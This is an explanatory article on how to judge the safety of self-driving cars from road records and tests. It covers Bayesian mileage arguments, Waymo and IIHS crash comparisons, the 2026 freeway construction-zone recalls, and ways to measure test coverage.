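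### Counting what the assessor already knows

The 95% in these calculations means that a car as bad as the benchmark would pass the test only about 5% of the time, not that this particular car has a 95% chance of being safe. To estimate that chance, an assessor must start with an opinion about the car's safety, called a prior, and update it with the road record using Bayes' rule. The danger is that an optimistic assessor will choose an optimistic prior and later mistake it for a finding.

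*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) applies conservative Bayesian inference, a more cautious method, to self-driving cars. It objects that earlier mileage calculations ignored everything an assessor might know before road testing. A follow-up, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), extends the method and argues that people can easily misuse ordinary Bayesian analysis accidentally.

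In the conservative version, the assessor states only what the evidence supports and leaves the rest of the prior blank. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) uses two main statements. One is how confident the assessor is that the system meets its engineering target, based on evidence such as independent test results, the rigour of the development process and experience with comparable systems. The other is a floor, the lowest failure rate the system could plausibly achieve. Published benchmarks can help set this floor, since even the best pedestrian detectors still miss some people.

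Many priors fit those two statements. The method uses the one that leaves the assessor least confident after seeing the road record, and that level of confidence is the result. This prior is a worst case, and the assessor doesn't have to believe it.

Take an assessor who is 90% confident, before any driving, that a car causes deaths at no more than a tenth of the human rate *h*. (The figures are invented.) The assessor wants to be 95% confident that the car is no worse than a human driver. While nobody has died, the least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly a tenth of the human rate, which is the worst that a good car could be. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate, where a bad car has its best chance of a clean record. After *n* miles without a death, the confidence is

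0.9 exp(−0.1*hn*) / [0.9 exp(−0.1*hn*) + 0.1 exp(−*hn*)]

An assessor who starts out 90% confident reaches 95% after about 76 million miles, a little over a quarter of the RAND figure. But if the assessor starts out only 50% confident, the car needs 300 million miles, more than the RAND figure. The saving comes entirely from the initial 90%, so an auditor should ask where that number came from. There is little evidence that safety cases and good procedures produce safe cars, so 90% would be hard to defend for a first product.

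A death greatly increases the distance needed, because it changes which prior is least favourable. If a good car might be almost perfect, a death is very surprising for a good car and so is strong evidence of a bad one. If the assessor in the example sets the floor at one death per 100 billion miles, a single death raises the total distance needed from 76 million miles to about 710 million. Without a floor, no distance would be enough after a death.

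### A log that leaves out the type of failure

In their August 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad examine what happens when a log records that the software failed but not how. Their example is a safety monitor, software in the car that checks each planned movement and either allows it or intervenes. It can fail by intervening for no reason, which is a false alarm, or by missing a real danger. They count the monitor's decisions instead of miles.

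Their assessor begins 90% confident that the monitor fails on no more than about one decision in 9 billion. As long as the monitor never fails, every version of the calculation gives the same answer, so missing detail makes no difference. When the monitor fails once, after about 900 billion correct decisions, the assessor's confidence drops below 95%.

If the log leaves out the type of failure, restoring confidence takes roughly 10 billion more correct decisions. If the log records the type and the assessor can set a tiny lower bound on the rate of each type, it takes about 10 trillion. If the assessor can set a lower bound only on the combined rate of the two types, confidence falls to zero and no number of correct decisions restores it.

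It seems odd that knowing more should leave the assessor so much worse off. Suppose the failure was a missed danger. An assessor with a floor only under the combined rate of missed dangers and false alarms can't rule out that a good monitor fails only through false alarms and almost never misses a danger. If so, a good monitor would be very unlikely to produce this failure, so the monitor is probably a bad one that had been lucky until now. The problem doesn't show when the log records only "one failure", because a good monitor might well fail once.

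So an assessor can use the data "conservatively" and still be far too optimistic. The method finds the worst case among the priors for a given description of the data. If that description doesn't distinguish types of failure, the method leaves out the worst combination of types. Salako and Muhammad propose that when the types are unknown, the assessor should calculate the confidence for every possible combination and use the lowest. Two failures, for example, could be two false alarms, two misses, or one of each.

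The numbers are illustrative, and the paper does not convert failures per decision into crashes per mile. Recording the type of failure also takes judgement. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, and the answer depends on a simulation. Still, an auditor has reason to ask for the detail before accepting the total. California's old disengagement counts had a similar defect.

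### What a fleet average can hide

Pooling miles from different conditions can be just as misleading. A fleet might cause 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles in ordinary weather and 10 in heavy rain, and drive 5% of its miles in heavy rain. Its average would be just under 1 death per 100 million miles, which beats the human figure of 1.09 even though the fleet is 20 times as dangerous in heavy rain. To show from the road record that the car beats 1.09 in heavy rain too, the fleet would need 275 million death-free miles in heavy rain, or 5.5 billion miles in all. Developers therefore stage rare conditions in tests instead of waiting for them to occur on the road.

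Real fleets have similar gaps. Of Waymo's 271.3 million miles, 92.1 million were in Phoenix and only 8.6 million in Atlanta. Even with no deaths, the Atlanta miles alone could rule out only death rates above about 35 per 100 million miles, 32 times the national rate for human drivers. None of the cities Waymo reports on gets much snow, so its record contains almost no evidence about driving in snow.

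In the keynote talk *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Popov (2026) proposes estimating a car's accident rate separately for each operating condition. The assessor also estimates the share of miles the car will drive in each condition, then multiplies each rate by its share and adds the results to get an overall accident rate. Both the rates and the shares are uncertain, and the assessor updates them as the car drives more miles.

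This can raise the predicted risk even when nobody has had an accident. In Popov's example, which uses accident rates far higher than any real fleet's, five cars drive 100 miles each through five conditions. The assessor expects them to drive a tenth of their miles in the riskiest condition, but they drive a quarter of them there. The accident-free driving lowers the estimated rate in every condition, but the shift towards the riskiest condition outweighs this, and the overall predicted rate rises by about 7%. An assessor who pooled the miles would see only 500 miles without an accident and become more confident that the cars were safe.

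The fleet average may also be wrong for any particular car. One of the five cars spent 45 of its 100 miles in the riskiest condition, and another spent 7. On the same figures, the first car's predicted accident rate is about a third higher than the second's, although both are the same model.

Popov uses this to criticize conservative Bayesian inference. When there were no accidents, the supposedly conservative method was slightly more optimistic than his own. After two accidents in 500 miles, it became so pessimistic that he considered it useless. Salako and Muhammad reply that the method would have been conservative if the analysis had accounted for the operating conditions. They are right about the mathematics, but their reply largely concedes Popov's point, since it means the method can still be too optimistic when an assessor leaves out something important. His complaint about pessimism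 is weaker, because a sharp loss of confidence after one or two accidents may simply reflect how little the assessor knew beforehand.

Separating the conditions has drawbacks, though. Somebody has to choose the prior that Popov's assessor needs for each condition. Each condition also has fewer miles, so the estimates are less certain. Waymo pools its miles across software releases for this reason. A reasonable compromise is to publish the pooled figure along with the miles and events in each condition, so that a reviewer can see which conditions have little evidence.

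Some dangers aren't tied to a particular road or type of weather. Koopman (2025) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, that a net failure rate can hide "risk transfer". For example, a fleet might save many passengers' lives while killing more pedestrians than human drivers would.

### Are the miles independent, and do conditions stay the same?

The calculations so far assume that every mile carries the same risk, independent of the others. But failures can come in clusters, because every car in a fleet runs similar software and one bad map or storm can affect many of them on the same evening. If fatal failures came in groups of three on average, the groups would be a third as frequent as the deaths. A clean record would then be easier to get by luck, so the required 275 million miles would become 825 million.

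Salako and Muhammad tested the assumption that their safety monitor's decisions were independent, using a model in which the result of one decision can affect the next. They varied how strongly the assessor believed in independence. If the assessor had any doubt, the conservative confidence rose at first as the clean record grew, then fell and eventually approached zero.

A very long clean run starts to look suspicious. A good monitor that fails at random once in 10,000 decisions would almost certainly fail somewhere in a million, but a bad monitor whose failures come in long bunches could easily get through a million cleanly if conditions stayed easy. The longer the clean run, the better the bad monitor explains it. This is the most sceptical view, and few assessors would hold it, but it suggests that another million miles on the same quiet streets may add very little evidence of safety.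 Miles in new conditions do more to rule out a bad monitor.

The other assumption is that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Koopman calls the RAND study dated partly because each software update, which may come weekly, could invalidate earlier experience, as could each change in the environment. If miles driven before an update no longer count, even the largest fleet may never drive enough miles on one version to reach a conclusion about deaths.

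One response is to study how reliability changes as a company updates its software. Zhao and colleagues did this with disengagement data from 51 months of Waymo's public road tests, using models of how software reliability improves over time. They found that the models could help in planning tests, as long as someone regularly checked the predictions against what happened and corrected them. But planning tests is a more modest goal than proving safety, and disengagements are a poor stand-in for crashes.

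Another response is to limit the harm while there is still little evidence of safety. Salako and Muhammad describe 2022 work by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini that links the pace of a rollout to the cars' safety record so far. The company starts with a few cars and adds more only as their record supports a prediction that the fleet will operate safely over the next period. An early mistake then affects only a small fleet, although the prediction still depends on the next period being much like the last.

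## What do the crash records of working robotaxis show?

Waymo compares the crashes in its 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and publishes the results on a public web page. The figures cover only surface streets. They include every crash regardless of fault, and injuries to anyone involved, including people outside the Waymo.

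| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row depends on very few crashes. Waymo's percentages imply three, compared with about 58 for human drivers. The usual 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%. The injury figure is based on about 183 Waymo crashes, compared with 1,024 for human drivers, which gives a narrower range of 79% to 85%. These ranges account only for chance variation in Waymo's count, not for errors in the human figures.

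Waymo describes its cars as "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver", according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). This claim is true of the most serious crashes, but for injury crashes in general the figure is between five and six times.

The benefit varies a lot by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, while human drivers would have had 404. Waymo had 88 rear-end injury crashes, while human drivers would have had 169, a reduction of only 48%. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes.

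Waymo's researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, first with data from 7.1 million miles of driving and then with data from 56.7 million. The later paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), sorted crashes into eleven types and matched the figures for human drivers to Waymo's by vehicle type, road type and location.

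Insurance claims show a similar pattern. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were still 86% and 90%. Waymo had nine property claims and two injury claims, according to AI CERTs, a certification company. With only two injury claims, the true reduction in injury claims could be anywhere from about 71% to 99%. Claims data have the advantage of not depending on anyone calling the police. But people claim against whoever they hold responsible, so the study mostly leaves out crashes that someone else caused.

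### Building the human benchmark

Human drivers don't log their miles or report every minor crash, so researchers have to estimate the human crash rate. Waymo starts with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on surface streets. Dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so Waymo weights the human rate towards the areas where its cars drive most.

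For injury crashes, Waymo also corrects for those that never reach the police. NHTSA, the federal regulator, estimates that 32% go unreported, so Waymo divides the police-reported human rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, Waymo's 82% reduction would be 74%. The 32% is a national estimate that combines several sources and may be wrong for a particular city, and Waymo says it is not straightforward to put a confidence interval on it. However, the airbag comparison, which doesn't use the correction, also shows an 82% reduction.

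Analysts must also choose whether to count crashes or crashed vehicles. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed cars and its own miles, so the human figure must count vehicles too. American crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so an analyst who uses the number of crashes from a government summary will understate the human rate by nearly half. Waymo's reduction would then appear to be about 68%.

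Jalopnik raised another statistical objection in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, arguing that Waymo has too few crashes and miles to compare with the millions of crashes and billions of miles of human drivers. This objection is mostly mistaken, because the uncertainty in the comparison depends mainly on the size of Waymo's own crash count. Similarly, if a class of 20 pupils sits an exam, its pass rate is uncertain because there are only 20 pupils, and it hardly matters whether the comparison group has 1,000 pupils or 100,000.

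### A count by outside researchers

The most useful check on Waymo's figures comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined the crash reports that companies sent to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. They merged 1,692 records into 977 incidents, since companies often file several reports on one crash. They then removed incidents that happened off public roads or with a human driving, along with events that weren't really crashes, such as running over small debris.

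That left 736 crashes, most of them trivial. The three researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. At least two had to agree, and they discussed the crashes where no two did. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22% of the crashes.

This one judgment decides whether Waymo looks better or worse than human drivers:

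| Which driverless Waymo crashes count | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers (4.06) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the cleaned federal reports | 372 | 7.4 | 83% more |
| "Yes" or "maybe" reportable to police | 64 | 1.28 | 68% fewer |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% fewer |

Teoh and colleagues use the middle row, which has a 95% interval of 60% to 75% fewer crashes. The top row is unfair because it compares all Waymo crashes, however minor, with only the human crashes that were reported to police. The middle row seems about right and may even understate the reduction, because the reports mention police involvement in only 68% of the crashes coded "yes". For injury crashes, the reduction was 81%, with an interval of 68% to 89%. The researchers couldn't tell whether seven further crashes caused injuries, but if all seven did, the reduction would be about 72%.

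The study isn't fully independent of Waymo. Teoh and Kidd helped Waymo researchers write a checklist for such comparisons, and the mileage figures come from Waymo. But the difference would disappear only if Waymo had overstated its miles more than threefold, which seems very unlikely.

The two analyses disagree sharply about the injury-crash rate of human drivers in San Francisco. Waymo estimates 6.71 per million miles, and IIHS estimates 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains nearly all of the gap in Phoenix and Los Angeles, where its uncorrected human rates are 1.33 and 1.69, against 1.33 and 1.73 from IIHS. In San Francisco, Waymo's uncorrected rate is still 4.56.

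Geography probably explains much of the rest. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weighted its figure towards the dense streets where its cars drive. If Waymo used the IIHS rate, with the correction for unreported crashes, its reduction in San Francisco would be 64% instead of 90%. Waymo's local benchmark is fairer in principle, but it makes such a large difference that an auditor should rebuild it from the underlying data. An auditor can do this because Waymo publishes crash counts and mileage for small squares of the map.

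Smaller groups of crashes support much weaker conclusions. IIHS found three Waymo crashes with cyclists, a slightly higher rate per mile than for human drivers, but the uncertainty interval ran from 62% lower to 269% higher. Waymo's larger record provides much better evidence, with nine cyclist injury crashes against an expected 65. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate about 3% above the human rate, based on two Waymo crashes.

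### Empty cars and changing software

The journalist Zipper (2026) summed up the sceptical view in the title of his January article, *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. Koopman, the engineer who led the drafting of UL 4600, considers Waymo's claims overstated. Some of the critics' objections would shrink the estimated benefit, but the reduction can be roughly calculated.

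Robotaxis often drive empty, which makes it harder to compare their injury rates with those of human drivers. A human-driven car always has someone inside who could be hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS sample were empty. Of the crashes with empty Waymos, 19% caused a known or possible injury, compared with 45% of those with people on board. If the higher rate had applied to all 64, there would have been about 29 such crashes instead of 21. Applying the same increase to Waymo's latest figures would cut the reduction in injury crashes from 82% to about 75%. The airbag figures should not have this problem, because Waymo's airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car.

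Empty trips also put fewer people at risk, which is a benefit unless those trips add traffic. Waymo argues that total traffic would have to grow by more than 80% before its service caused a net increase in crashes. This is the wrong calculation, because the effect on crashes depends on how passengers would otherwise have travelled, which crash records don't show. If a robotaxi replaces a human-driven car, it could drive more than five miles for every mile replaced before injury crashes rose. But if it replaces a train journey, every mile adds some risk of a crash.

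Another objection is that Waymo's software kept changing while the miles accumulated. At the end of 2025, after 170.7 million miles, Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, or 544 fewer. By June 2026 the total was 841 fewer. The additional 297, over about 100 million miles, again amount to a reduction of roughly 82%, so the benefit continued through six months of updates. This is good evidence about the company's recent releases on average, but the next update could still make the cars less safe.

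Critics also question which years the human crash rates come from, since the pandemic changed how people drove. In the IIHS data, the human crash rate in Phoenix was 4.21 per million miles in 2022 and 5.55 in 2024. Using the 2022 rate instead of the 2024 rate would turn an 82% reduction into 76%. Some of the rise in the human crash rate may not be real, because the official mileage estimates for Phoenix and San Francisco also changed sharply in 2024, possibly because of a data error.

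Neither study could adjust for time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, and in the IIHS sample, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If that is because Waymo does more of its driving at night, the comparison is biased against Waymo.

The average human driver is also a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Even if Waymo's cars are safer than that average, they may not be safe enough.

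There have been too few deaths to compare the death rates of robotaxis and human drivers. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the IIHS data, but human drivers would have had only about one over the same 50 million miles. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging but depend on the simulator.

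### Harm that doesn't enter the count

When Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, it leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. If a Waymo stops suddenly and a cyclist swerves into a parked van, the crash may appear in the federal reports but not in Waymo's comparison. The company has a fair reason for this, because police records of human crashes also leave out vehicles that weren't touched. But if robotaxis cause this kind of harm more often than people do, the comparison won't show it.

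Some harm involves no crash. In March 2026 a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Waymos have also driven past stopped school buses, which doesn't count in crash records unless somebody gets hurt. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports that sudden braking in Waymo and Zoox cars has injured the companies' test drivers, some of whom needed months off work. *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (Yarin and Anand, 2026), by two former safety managers at the ride-hailing company Lyft, distinguishes preventing crashes from protecting the riders and everyone the car passes. An auditor would need separate records for these events, such as complaints from fire departments and reports of passenger injuries.

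Some people would narrow the count further to crashes that the robotaxi caused, which would make Waymo look better. IIHS judged the Waymo to be the main contributor, or possibly so, in only 10 of the 64 crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed federal reports on 78 crashes that caused an injury or fired an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. But the companies write these reports themselves, so outsiders are judging blame from one side's account.

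Koopman, in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, objects to filtering crashes by blame. He has a point, because a robotaxi that brakes hard for no reason may escape legal blame when the car behind hits it, even though it helped cause the crash. IIHS found that Waymos ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Waymos were also hit from behind 40% less often, but that estimate is based on 13 crashes, and its uncertainty interval just includes no difference. So there is no sign that Waymos are hit from behind more often than other cars, but the evidence that they are hit less often is limited.

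### New York's professional drivers

In July 2026 a research programme at Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans compared Waymo with a more demanding benchmark, the drivers of New York's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts. Robotaxis would mostly replace these drivers if they came to the city. Open Plans' report, *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes overall than these drivers, but 1.5 times their rate of crashes causing death or serious injury.

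Comparing Waymos with for-hire vehicles is sensible, and Waymo's main analysis doesn't do it. Waymo says that no public data on taxi and ride-hailing crashes cover a wide enough range of outcomes. But the report's finding of a higher rate is very weak, because it compares 16 crashes by for-hire vehicles in New York with three by Waymos nationwide, as Gothamist reported. With counts that small, the true ratio could be anything from about 0.3 to 5. Kelly McGuinness, a co-author, told Gothamist that pro-robotaxi claims are thin because the cars "just haven't driven enough". That is a reasonable complaint about serious crashes in a single city, but it applies at least as strongly to her own report's ratio.

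The result depends heavily on one of the three Waymo crashes, without which the ratio would fall from 1.5 to 1.0. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) reports that on 19 January 2025 an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when a Tesla hit the line of stopped cars at 98 miles per hour. The Tesla killed a person in another car, which then bumped the Waymo. It would be unfair to exclude this crash without also excluding any of the 16 New York crashes in which the for-hire driver was a bystander.

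The report also appears to use two definitions of serious injury. *Robotaxi NYC safety case doesn't hold up*, by Long Branch Mike, says the report rates for-hire drivers about 14 times safer than the city's average driver. City Journal says the figure for all drivers came from police records, which used a broad definition that includes concussions and fractures, while the for-hire figure came from the city's taxi regulator, which defines serious injury differently. City Journal finds the result hard to believe because yellow taxis have more injury crashes and more deaths than drivers in general. A gap that large is much more likely to come from the different definitions than from safer driving.

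Waymo's three crashes also happened in other cities, because it has only tested in New York with a safety driver, under a permit that expired in March 2026. A fair comparison would need one definition of serious injury, the same streets and many more miles. Without one, nobody knows whether Waymo is safer than New York's professional drivers.

### What an outsider can check

American researchers can do this work because NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies since 2021 to report crashes within 30 seconds of the automated system being on. An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 raised the damage threshold closer to the one for police reports. This should remove many trivial scrapes from the data, but total counts from before and after that date aren't comparable. Injury and airbag crashes can be tracked over time more reliably, since companies must still report all of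 them. Waymo (2025) explains in its release notes how it handled the change.

An outsider can download Waymo's list of crashes, match each one to its federal report, and recalculate the published rates. Outsiders can't do this for other companies, even with a complete list of crashes, because they also need the mileage, which the order doesn't require companies to report. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS's summary of its study, notes that only Waymo voluntarily provides its driverless miles.

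The reports also have gaps. Nearly all the descriptions that Teoh and colleagues read had some text blacked out, and some were entirely blank. The researchers want NHTSA to ban complete redaction, mark one main record per crash, record injuries on the scale that police use, and require monthly mileage reports for each location. They also warn that reading every description by hand will become impractical as fleets grow.

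Tesla is the hardest large company to assess. In its 2025 reports on robotaxi crashes, it withheld the descriptions as confidential business information, so readers could see that a crash had happened but not how. An auditor should check whether Tesla's newer reports in the current federal file are fuller. According to a headline quoted in *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* (2026), Tesla's Austin cars were four times worse than human drivers, even with safety monitors on board. That may be right, but to verify it an auditor would need to know how many miles the cars drove and whether the human figure included equally minor bumps. The 372 Waymo reports show that a mismatch in which crashes are counted can make a safer fleet look more dangerous.

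Waymo's results are therefore poor evidence about other companies, as Koopman also argues. The history of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, supports this point. Cruise drove in some of the same cities as Waymo, and IIHS judged 35% of its reported crashes serious enough to involve the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's. That doesn't prove that Cruise crashed more often, because its mileage is missing. In 2023, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and Cruise stopped driverless operations that October. NHTSA later reached a consent order with the company because Cruise had failed to report the crash fully.

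## How can anyone tell whether the tests covered enough?

Waymo's crash comparison covers only surface streets and the dangers its cars happened to meet there. To find out how a car handles rarer situations, developers and auditors have to stage them on a track or in a simulator and decide when they have staged enough.

Testers usually start with a scenario, such as another car cutting in. That description fits countless different events, and testers need specific ones. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the University of Michigan define these by first reducing the scenario to a few numbers, called parameters. For a cut-in, these are the gap between the two cars and the difference in their speeds when the other car starts to move sideways. The other car then changes lanes at a constant speed,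 whatever the tested car does.

The team then finds out which gaps and speeds occur in real traffic. For *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), they extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public collection of recorded driving. They grade each combination by how hard the tested car must brake to avoid a collision. If the car is closing at speed *v* on a vehicle a distance *d* ahead, the answer is roughly *v*²/(2*d*). At a closing speed of 5 metres per second, the grades work out like this:

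| Gap | Braking needed | Risk level |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.25 m/s² | Trivial |
| 10 m | 1.25 m/s² | Low |
| 5 m | 2.5 m/s² | Medium |
| 2 m | 6.25 m/s² | High |
| 1.5 m | 8.3 m/s² | Infeasible |

The boundaries between the levels come mostly from recorded human braking. A high-risk case, for example, needs harder braking than people used in about 99% of the recorded events. The team discards trivial cases, which any car would pass, and infeasible ones, which no car could pass. It then picks test cases from the rest, sampling high-risk cases more densely. For cut-ins, this produced 36 test cases.

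Testing 36 points in a continuous range requires an assumption about the untested points between them. Liu and colleagues assume that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones, and they count a narrower range of cases as similar if the case is hard. They use this assumption to attach 95% confidence to a pass. The assumption is reasonable for brakes, since slightly more distance always helps, but less so for software, which can switch abruptly from one plan to another when a nearby car moves by half a metre.

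### Known and unknown dangers

ISO 21448 is the standard for systems that perform badly without any fault. It sorts situations by whether the car handles them safely and whether the developer knows about them. The examples in this table are invented.

| | The car handles it safely | The car does not |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer knows** | Stopping at a red light, after thousands of tests | Braking late for pedestrians in low sun |
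| **The developer doesn't know** | Passing a parade float, which nobody has tried | Mistaking a mural of a road for a road |

Testing turns unknown situations into known ones. Engineers can then fix the unsafe ones, or narrow the operational design domain (ODD) so that the car never meets them. The goal under the standard is to make the number of unsafe situations, both known and unknown, small enough to accept. A developer can measure progress on known dangers by counting the ones still to fix, but nobody can count the unknown ones.

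### The closed freeway lanes

By autumn 2026, freeway construction zones were a known danger for Waymo, which had already recalled its cars over them. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in July, Waymos drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix on six occasions in April. On 18 May, seven more Waymos drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo concluded that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

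Waymo restricted freeway driving and changed the software so that each car recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority, and slows down when it might be in one. All its driverless cars had the fix by 29 June. Public freeway rides resumed a month later, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports at least eight more similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo released another software update on 6 November, but three days later three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed off with cones.

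On 5 November three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the California DMV called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety and barred them from the state's freeways until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem.

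Waymo then paused freeway driving everywhere. This was the second time in 2026 that it had halted freeway rides in California over safety (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It also filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles. As of 30 November, the company was still working on a permanent fix (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

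Waymo says the autumn incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would be missing from its crash comparison even if the comparison included freeways.

These cases would also be easy to miss on a checklist. After the June fix, somebody could have ticked "freeway construction zone" as tested, but that label covers many layouts, including a closure sign on a ramp and a gap between two cones. Waymo's explanation of the May incidents also suggests that the car may have had to handle a closure and another hazard at once. A car can pass separate tests for each hazard and still fail when they occur together.

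The July filing describes what the June software changed but not how Waymo tested it, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests left out closures like the autumn ones or included them in a simulation that was too easy. Waymo would need more test cases to fix the first problem and a better simulator to fix the second. An auditor should ask for the tests behind the June fix and compare them with the eleven autumn incidents.

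Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of Waymo's violations for passing stopped school buses came after an update in late 2025, so NHTSA is investigating whether the update failed to fix the problem.

Keeping the cars off freeways is a blunt remedy, but it also protects against kinds of freeway closure that nobody has thought to test.

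### Four ways to count coverage

The simplest way to measure coverage is to list scenarios and calculate the share that the developer has tested. This is easy to audit, but a developer who writes the list can reach 100% by keeping it short. A list written by someone else is better, though it still includes only the scenarios its writers thought of.

A more detailed measure is the range of parameters tested. A developer might report testing cut-ins with gaps from 2 to 50 metres and closing speeds of up to 10 metres per second. This works well with two parameters, but a real cut-in also involves rain, the angle of the sun, the curve of the road, the size of the other vehicle and whatever is in the next lane. Ten parameters with ten values each have ten billion combinations.

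Testers can reduce the number of cases by covering every pair of values, which takes a few hundred cases at most. If the list included both closures and other freeway hazards, some tests would combine the two. But testing pairs can miss failures that need three conditions at once, and testers can't vary a parameter that isn't on the list.

Another approach is to measure what share of real crashes the tests resemble. Liu and colleagues chose 14 driving skills related to the types of crash that made up 63.3% of all crashes reported in Washtenaw County, Michigan, in 2021. This share is harder to manipulate because the developer doesn't choose which crashes happen. However, a test can represent a type of crash without covering most crashes of that type. For example, rear-end crashes happen on ice as well as on dry roads, but the Michigan test assumed fair weather.

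Crash records also mostly describe human mistakes. Sober drivers generally understand what a row of cones means, so human crashes would give little warning that a robotaxi might drive between the cones.

Developers can also sort recorded driving into scenario types and report what share of the miles the tested types cover. A figure of 99.9% leaves out 1,000 miles in every million, and Waymo drives millions of miles a week. The miles left out are probably more dangerous than average, since they contain the strangest situations.

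None of these measures includes situations that nobody thought of. But statisticians can estimate how often new types of event will turn up, using a method named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. They divide the number of event types seen exactly once by the total number of events. If a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual events, and 50 types have been seen only once, the chance that the next unusual event will be of a new type is about 50/10,000, or 0.5%.

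This may be the most useful coverage figure an auditor can request. If one-off events keep appearing at the same rate, the developer is still far from having seen everything. But the estimate doesn't measure how dangerous the next new event will be, and it assumes that future driving will resemble past driving. It also depends on how staff sort the events. For example, if they file every closed lane under "construction zone", Waymo's autumn incidents add no new types.

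### Making rare dangers common

Simulators can cover far more miles than a road fleet, but if dangerous events are as rare as on real roads, nearly all those miles are uneventful, and measuring the rate of rare crashes takes an enormous number of miles. Importance sampling avoids the need for so many miles. The tester makes dangerous events more frequent in the simulation than on real roads, then corrects for the difference when calculating the crash rate.

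Suppose that in real traffic, another driver runs a red light in front of the car once per million miles. The tester makes this a thousand times more frequent, so it happens once per thousand miles. Over 100,000 simulated miles, the car meets about 100 drivers running red lights. Suppose it hits 20 of them.

The tester counts each of these 20 crashes as 1/1000 of a crash, which gives 0.02 crashes in 100,000 miles, or 0.2 per million. This matches real driving, where the car would meet one such driver per million miles and hit a fifth of them. Counting each as a full crash would give a rate of 200 per million miles, which is far too high. Without importance sampling, the tester would need about 100 million miles to see 20 of these crashes.

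The general formula is

P(crash) ≈ (1/*n*) Σ *w*(*xᵢ*) *c*(*xᵢ*), where *w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

Here *n* is the number of simulated trips, and *c*(*xᵢ*) is 1 if trip *i* ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The weight *w* is the probability of the trip in real traffic, *p*, divided by its probability in the altered traffic, *q*. If the tester alters several events in one trip, their weights multiply. Three manoeuvres that are each ten times more likely than normal give the trip a weight of 1/1000.

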